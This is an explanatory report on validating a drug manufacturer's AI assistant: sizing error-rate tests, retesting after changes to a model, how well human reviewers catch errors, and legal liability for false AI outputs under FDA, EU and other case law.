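The test plan for the new hold time used 300 paraphrases to support an error rate below 1%. The same calculation works for any number of questions. If a model gets a share p of questions wrong, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test:

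p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 questions, p is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same result, so 3,000 clean answers support a limit of about 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a model worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being better than the limit.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good models. For each number of allowed errors, the table shows how many questions the company needs to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and how often a model with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass.

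| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a model with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The company must choose a row before the test. If it starts with 299 questions, finds an error and then extends the test to 473, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Repeating the whole test until the model passes is also misleading. A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-question test in a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even with new questions each time. This is a good reason for the rule in the draft Annex 22 that companies record how often they have used their test data.

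The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 300 questions cover 30 vessels in ten wordings each, and the model tends to get a vessel either always right or always wrong, the test contains only about 30 independent cases. A test with no errors then limits the error rate only to about 10%. Asking one question 300 times measures how much the model's answers to it vary, but gives very little information about other questions.

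A good overall result can hide a weak subgroup. If 15 of the 300 questions concern sticky products and the model answers them all correctly, the error rate for sticky products could still be as high as 18%. The draft's rule that every subgroup must be large enough addresses this but makes the test much bigger, since a 1% error limit for each of five subgroups requires about 1,500 questions.

The limit also does not reflect how serious the errors are, and an error rate of 1% may be too high. At 40 questions a day, it would mean 146 wrong answers a year.

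Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often operators make mistakes without the assistant. The draft Annex 22 requires the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau observes that most organizations have never measured their human error rate. The drug maker could watch operators look up a limit in the written procedure 1,000 times. If they get it wrong four times, the rate is 0.4%, and the assistant would need 748 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower. Four errors are also too few to estimate the human rate precisely, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

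### What to retest after a change

The draft Annex 22 requires a company to assess any change to a model, the system around it or the process it supports, and to fully justify any decision not to retest. How much a change can affect depends on where the company keeps its knowledge.

| Change | Answers it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New revision of a document in the index | Answers whose retrieved passages change | Questions about the document, and every test question for which the search now returns different passages |
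| New value in a database record | Answers that use the record | The lookup, and a few questions about that vessel |
| Changed tool, such as a new description or result format | Any answer for which the model might call a tool | The choice among all tools, the arguments and the handling of failed lookups |
| Retrained adapter | Any answer | The full test plan, including questions about unrelated subjects |
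| New base model from the supplier | Any answer | The full test plan, after adjusting the search and instructions and training a new adapter |

With retrieval, engineers can identify exactly which test questions a new document affects. They run the search for every question before and after the update, without asking the model to answer. If the passages, instructions and model are unchanged, there is no new reason to expect a different answer, so the earlier result still stands. Of 2,000 test questions, perhaps 40 would now retrieve different passages, and staff need to retest only those and any new questions about revision 7.

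This saves a lot of work. A company with 500 procedures that revises each one every two years makes 250 changes a year. If staff ran the 760-question plan from the hold-time example after each change and spent four hours reading the answers each time, they would spend 1,000 hours a year on reading alone.

The company can't take such a shortcut with a retrained adapter, because training changes weights that the model uses for every question. Kaplan and colleagues found that training on new facts can damage the model's knowledge of old facts with similar names, and nobody can list the affected facts in advance. The company could retrain only once a quarter and run four full tests a year, but then revision 7 might wait three months.

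When a company changes a tool, it can test the program itself like any other software, but it needs separate tests of how the model uses the tool. If an engineer rewrites the description of the storage-time lookup to mention vessels, the model may start to call that lookup for questions about hold times, even though nobody changed the hold-time lookup. A new result format can cause similar errors, since Sethi and colleagues found that the way a tool reported failure largely determined whether the model invented a value.

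When the base model changes, the company has to validate the whole system again, and it may not control the timing. If the contract gives it time to test the new version, it can run both versions on the same questions and read only the answers that differ. Otherwise, it may first learn of the change from a new fingerprint code or a drop in accuracy. Running a small automated test every night would help detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 1%.

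### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Both the draft annex and the arguments for relaxing it rely on people to catch what testing misses. Under the draft Annex 22, a company may test a model less if the model only advises a person who makes the decision, but the company must then document that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews and monitor the reviewer's performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. In an April 2026 warning letter, which Drapeau cites, the FDA faulted a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications without adequate review.

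Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case where such review failed. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations from procedure by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared several months of results by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. It gave low scores to deviations that lacked words such as "sterile", including some that should have been rated high-risk.

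This is one consultant's account of a client, without numbers, so it can't show how often reviewers miss errors. But its explanation of this case is convincing. Each reviewer saw one result at a time, and the error was visible only in the pattern across results. Afterwards the company required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it hadn't been trained on. The drug maker could look for similar patterns by counting its assistant's answers by building and by vessel every month, and investigating any group whose answers differ from the approved limits.

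Drapeau adds that a reviewer sees only a finished text, which reads just as confidently when it is wrong, and that people tend to trust automated results too readily. He suggests testing whether reviewers notice specific faults, such as an invented reference or a changed fact, under realistic time pressure. A company can do this by planting errors. If it mixes 30 wrong answers into 600 and the reviewers catch 24, their measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could be between about 61% and 92%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, between 0.15% and 0.8% of its answers would be wrong and still get past the reviewers.

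That estimate is probably too favorable. Reviewers read more carefully when they know they are being tested, and they stay more alert when one answer in 20 is wrong than when one in 50 is. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, since a wrong answer often comes from a document that looks right. The company should model the planted errors on those in its logs, and test the reviewers again when the supplier changes the model, because a new model may make different mistakes.

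On the factory floor, only the operator reviews the assistant's answers, and the operator asked because they didn't know the limit. An operator who remembers 72 from the old procedure has no reason to doubt an answer of 72. The company can display the passage from revision 7 beside the answer, so that checking takes a few seconds, but after months of correct answers operators may stop looking at it. Planting errors in a training system, where no real vessel is at risk, would show how many operators still check.

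## Who answers for a false output?

The operator who trusted the 72 is the last of several people and companies that had some part in it. Suppose that a software firm, not the drug maker, trained the January adapter and built the search. The supplier of the base model then comes first, the software firm second, and the drug maker, which put the assistant into service, third. Inside the drug maker, the head of cleaning owns the procedure, and a named employee checked the training examples.

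Who has to answer for a false output depends on who is asking. An inspector turns to the drug maker. An injured patient may sue several companies, and whichever one pays may try to recover the money from the others.

### Who controls the fault and who has the evidence

| Method | Fault behind the 72 | Who could have prevented it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Revision 6 was in the training set | The software firm, and the employee who checked the examples | The software firm, in its dataset register |
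| Fine-tuning | The base model guessed | The supplier, and the software firm that let the model answer without a document | The supplier, which keeps its training data secret |
| Retrieval | Revision 6 stayed in the index | Whoever runs the index, and the document owner if nobody told that team about revision 7 | The drug maker, in its document system and index log |
| Retrieval | The model ignored revision 7 | The software firm, through its instructions and checks, and the supplier | The drug maker, in its log of inputs and answers |
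| Tool use | The database record was out of date | The drug maker's data owner | The drug maker, in the record's history |
| Tool use | The model filled in the wrong vessel | The software firm, which could have used a barcode | Whoever logs the calls |

With retrieval and tool use, most faults arise in parts of the system the drug maker controls, and it has most of the evidence. It can investigate quickly, but it will rarely be able to blame anyone else. With fine-tuning, the drug maker may have to answer for a fault when another company holds the evidence. If the software firm goes out of business or refuses to share its register, the drug maker can't show that revision 6 was in the training set.

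The document owner and the reviewing employee are less able to answer for a false output than their titles suggest. The head of cleaning approved a correct revision on time and may never have heard of the index. The employee checked 14 question-answer pairs in January against revision 6, which was then in force, and the pairs were correct.

### A drug maker that relied on AI

The FDA has already dealt with a company that cited its AI as an explanation. From 28 to 30 October 2025, its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products labeled for shingles and genital herpes. They saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and had accepted its suppliers' test certificates without checking that they were reliable.

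The resulting warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, has a separate passage on artificial intelligence. Purolea had told the investigators that it used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records that would comply with FDA rules. The FDA replied that a company may use AI to help write documents but must check that they are accurate and compliant. Purolea had not done so, which violated section 211.22(c) on the duties of the quality control unit.

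The investigators also told Purolea that it had distributed drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended product. Purolea answered that it hadn't known about this legal requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output. The FDA cited the answer as an example of overreliance on AI.

Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and approve "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA also reminded the owner that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer is responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its contracts. It gave Purolea 15 working days to reply and warned of possible seizure or an injunction.

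According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, this was the first FDA warning letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. Earlier letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), thinks the FDA objected only to the lack of human review, not to drafting documents with AI. That seems right. The factory also had insects in it and would have received a letter anyway, so the case shows little about how the FDA would treat a well-run company whose assistant gave one wrong answer.

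The drug maker could still have trouble meeting the demand for clearance. Looking up a hold time is work under the manufacturing rules, and the 72 was an AI output. Read literally, the demand requires the quality unit to clear each answer before an operator acts on it. A fixed sentence filled in from the database would come closest to meeting that requirement, since the quality unit can approve the wording and the query once. An assistant that writes free text would need a reviewer on every shift to clear its answers.

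Individuals can be answerable too. Under the 1975 Supreme Court decision *United States v. Park*, US prosecutors can charge a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation of the drug laws, even if the manager took no part in it.

### False statements to customers, clients and courts

Inspectors act for the public, but a customer who loses money has to bring a claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but did not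 receive the reduction.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The link to the correct policy did not help the airline, so a company can't count on a citation to protect it when the cited source contradicts the answer.

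Air Canada's defense based on the terms of its tariff failed because it never produced them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure of $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* cautions that small-claims courts probably won't write the rules on AI and corporate liability. The decision binds no other court, but other courts could easily apply the same reasoning because it is ordinary negligence law.

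Many such errors never reach a court. In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told users about a nonexistent policy limiting each subscription to one device. Customers canceled, and a founder apologized publicly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* points out that an invented policy in a company's own support channel has the same authority for the customer as a real one.

Links to sources also failed to protect Google in Germany. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. None of the linked sources contained these connections, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026) treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the legal protection for search engines and hosting services didn't apply. Google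 had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, DW reports, because the summary was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds a practical reason from the written judgment, which is that victims of false summaries would have no remedy if the law treated the summaries as search results. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition. It must also pay 80% of the costs, which suggests the publishers did not win on every point. The order is a temporary injunction from a court of first instance, so other courts are free to disagree.

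A US court treated a warning to users differently. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the reply contained a false accusation of embezzlement against Walters. The court found that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the reply, that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI, and that he had suffered no damage. The case differs from the Munich one partly in its audience, since only one skeptical journalist read the false claim about Walters, while the summary in the Munich publishers' case was shown to the general public. The law also differs, because an injunction in Germany doesn't require fault. Meta settled a similar US case, brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, in August 2025.

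A user who types a plain question probably bears little responsibility. In a copyright case that Gesetze Bayern (2025) published, another Munich chamber held a model's operators responsible for its outputs. Responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who enters a simple prompt. An appeal is listed at the higher regional court.

People who sign a document answer for it whatever tool they used. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Courts in several countries have since penalized other lawyers for similar filings. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government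 that contained invented references. The lawyers and Deloitte had presented the text as their own professional work, so nobody had to establish how the model produced it to hold them responsible.

### Product liability in the EU

None of these cases involved an injury. For injuries, EU law changes for products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the preamble extends this to developers of AI systems. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products.

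The directive would change little in the case of the 72. If residue from the uncleaned vessel made a patient ill, the patient would sue over the medicine, which the law has long treated as a product. The drug maker would be liable whether the wrong limit came from a model, a slide or a supervisor.

The new rules matter more if the company also offers patients an app. Suppose the app tells a patient that an opened vial keeps for 72 hours, although the leaflet now gives 48, and the patient uses the vial after 60 hours and gets an infection. The drug maker is the app's manufacturer because its name is on it, even if a software firm built it. The supplier of the base model can also be liable, as a component manufacturer, if the model itself was defective and made the app defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. But the supplier is not liable if it proves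 that the defect came from the app's design, and it would have a good argument if the app's index contained an old leaflet.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They can't use this defense if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as they control the software. A company that forgets to load the new leaflet therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the app was correct when it was released.

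The patient still has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

1. A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, for instance a screenshot and a doctor's report, can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a file of raw log entries may not be enough.
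2. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. An infection from an old vial probably is.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

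The company can rebut each presumption. The court may also reduce the compensation if the patient was at fault, for example by ignoring a limit printed on the vial.

A false answer may not count as a defect, even though the new directive covers software, because the preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A company could argue that its app is like the newspaper. The patient would reply that software produced the wrong number, and that the software is the product. The patient's argument seems stronger because the app's whole function is to give answers,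 but no court has settled the question under the new directive.

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of private data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, so the drug maker could not claim for a ruined batch. Purely financial losses are also excluded, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses, so Moffatt would have gained nothing from the directive. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which announced on 13 October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent must bear the resulting losses.

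National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law, and some are late. Germany's parliament held its first reading of a bill on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The EU has no special AI rules for claims that depend on a company's fault. The European Commission proposed some in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones, while the center-right argued that the AI Act is enough. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't provide compensation for a customer in Moffatt's position.

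### False statements about a person

Data protection law applies to a false output about a person even if the output caused no loss. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can demand that an organization correct false data about them, normally within a month, and the organization must be able to show that it complies.

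Suppose the drug maker also fine-tuned its assistant on reports of past deviations, and the assistant tells a manager that Anna Berg left a vessel uncleaned when it was actually a colleague. If the name came from a retrieved report or a database record, the company can correct the entry and show Berg the new answer. If it came from the weights, the company has to use one of the repairs for fine-tuned facts, none of which is as quick or as easy to prove. Filtering the output would hide the statement, but whether this satisfies the law is disputed.

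Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna, concern false ChatGPT outputs about individuals. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block all information about the person. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was told that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer combined this invented crime with his real home town and the correct number of children. Newer versions searched the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

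Data protection authorities have disagreed on that point. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and that authorities have to examine each case. Under the Hamburg view, a reliable filter could be enough for Berg. If authorities find that her data is in the adapter, she might be able to insist on retraining.

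An organization that trains its own adapter on staff records decides what to train on and why, so it can't easily refer Berg to the supplier. The simplest precaution is to keep reports about named people out of the training set.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system at work. Providers have far more duties than deployers. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models and providers of the systems that companies build on them, and the two are easy to confuse.

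Ordinary fine-tuning almost never makes a company the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this figure is a rule of thumb for whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. If the base model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the two-hour run assumed earlier, a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would do 7.2 × 10¹⁸, about 1/460,000 of the threshold.

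For AI systems, the purpose matters more than the amount of training. The Act's strict duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. These duties probably don't apply to the bank with the mortgage assistant that Ojewale and colleagues describe, as long as the assistant only explains products. If the bank lets it judge whether applicants can afford a loan, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, whether it fine-tuned the model, connected it to documents or only rewrote its instructions.

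The bank would then need information from the supplier. Article 25 obliges the original provider to give the new provider documentation, technical access and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Companies that supply components must also agree in writing on what information they will provide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, allows fines for breaches of these two duties.

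The duties in Article 25 start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk duties, which is 2 December 2027 for the bank's loan assessments. A system already in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether a new adapter counts as a significant design change will probably depend on what it changes. An adapter trained on revision 7 alters one limit, which hardly seems enough, but one that teaches the assistant to rate loan applicants probably would count.

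### Do better records reduce liability?

Air Canada lost its contractual defense and the argument over the fare because it lacked evidence. A company that can produce records of the input, the answer, the approved source and its test results can show that it took reasonable care, and can defeat a claim about something the assistant never wrote.

But the same files can also prove carelessness. If the drug maker's log shows that an operator reported a wrong hold time on 3 March and that nobody acted before the incident on 10 March, a claimant needs little other evidence. One of the strongest documents against Air Canada was an email in which its own employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A validation report can also be used against an organization if it records a 2% error rate and a manager signed it.

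Whether complete logs help or hurt a company in court depends on which side loses when evidence is missing. Suppose ten customers claim that a company's assistant misled them, and six of them are right. With complete logs, the company loses those six cases. Without logs, if the customers must supply all the proof and only three of the six kept a screenshot, it loses three. If the court instead holds the missing records against the company, it could lose all ten.

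The EU's product liability rules are closer to the second court's approach, but they only require a defendant to disclose evidence at its disposal. A company that never kept a log therefore has nothing to hand over and may avoid the presumption that follows a refusal. It probably gains little from this, because the patient could instead argue that the defect is excessively difficult to prove, and the company would have nothing to rebut the resulting presumption with. If the law required the log, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, its absence might itself count as a breach of mandatory safety rules.

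Under the directive, liability for injuries doesn't depend on fault, so proof of care is no defense. Records still help a company show that its product wasn't defective or that something else caused the harm, and it needs them to recover money from a supplier. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury took long to appear. A company that deletes its app's answers after five years would lose that evidence while claims are still possible.

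Records therefore reduce liability mainly for a company that reads them and acts on what it finds. A drug maker that logs every answer but has nobody to follow up complaints might be worse off in court than one with no log, although the log would make no difference to its operators' safety. Medicines manufacturers have little choice about keeping records, because they must keep batch records and record every deviation.

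### What a contract can shift

Suppliers' standard terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking outputs, do not guarantee their accuracy, and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the drug maker pays $3,000 a month and has to destroy a batch worth $600,000, it can recover at most $36,000 under such a cap. Suppliers' promises to cover a customer's legal costs usually apply to copyright claims, not false statements.

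A contract can divide losses between companies, but it has much less effect on outsiders. Under the new directive, no contract can limit or exclude liability towards an injured person. The FDA holds the manufacturer responsible whatever it has agreed with contractors. A company's customer terms may limit its liability for purely financial losses, if it can produce them and consumer law allows them.

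If a manufacturer's product includes a component from a micro or small software supplier, a special rule lets the manufacturer agree not to claim back from the supplier the compensation it pays because of that component. If the drug maker had signed such a waiver with the software firm, the drug maker would bear the whole cost of the patient's infection, even if the firm had left the old leaflet in the index.

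A drug maker with some bargaining power should try to get a contract that assigns each fault in the table above to the company that could have prevented it. The software firm would pay if revision 6 was in a training set after the drug maker reported its withdrawal, and the drug maker would pay if it never reported the withdrawal. The contract should also cover missing evidence. If the software firm can't produce its dataset register within, say, ten days, the parties could treat the training set as the cause. This copies the directive's presumption into a relationship the directive doesn't cover, and gives the firm a reason to keep the register.

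Large suppliers of base models seldom negotiate such terms with one customer, so some of the risk will stay with the drug maker unless it buys insurance. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a separate policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. One wrong answer isn't enough for a claim. The drug maker would have to show that its assistant's error rate had risen, so it needs to have measured that rate before the first operator used the assistant.
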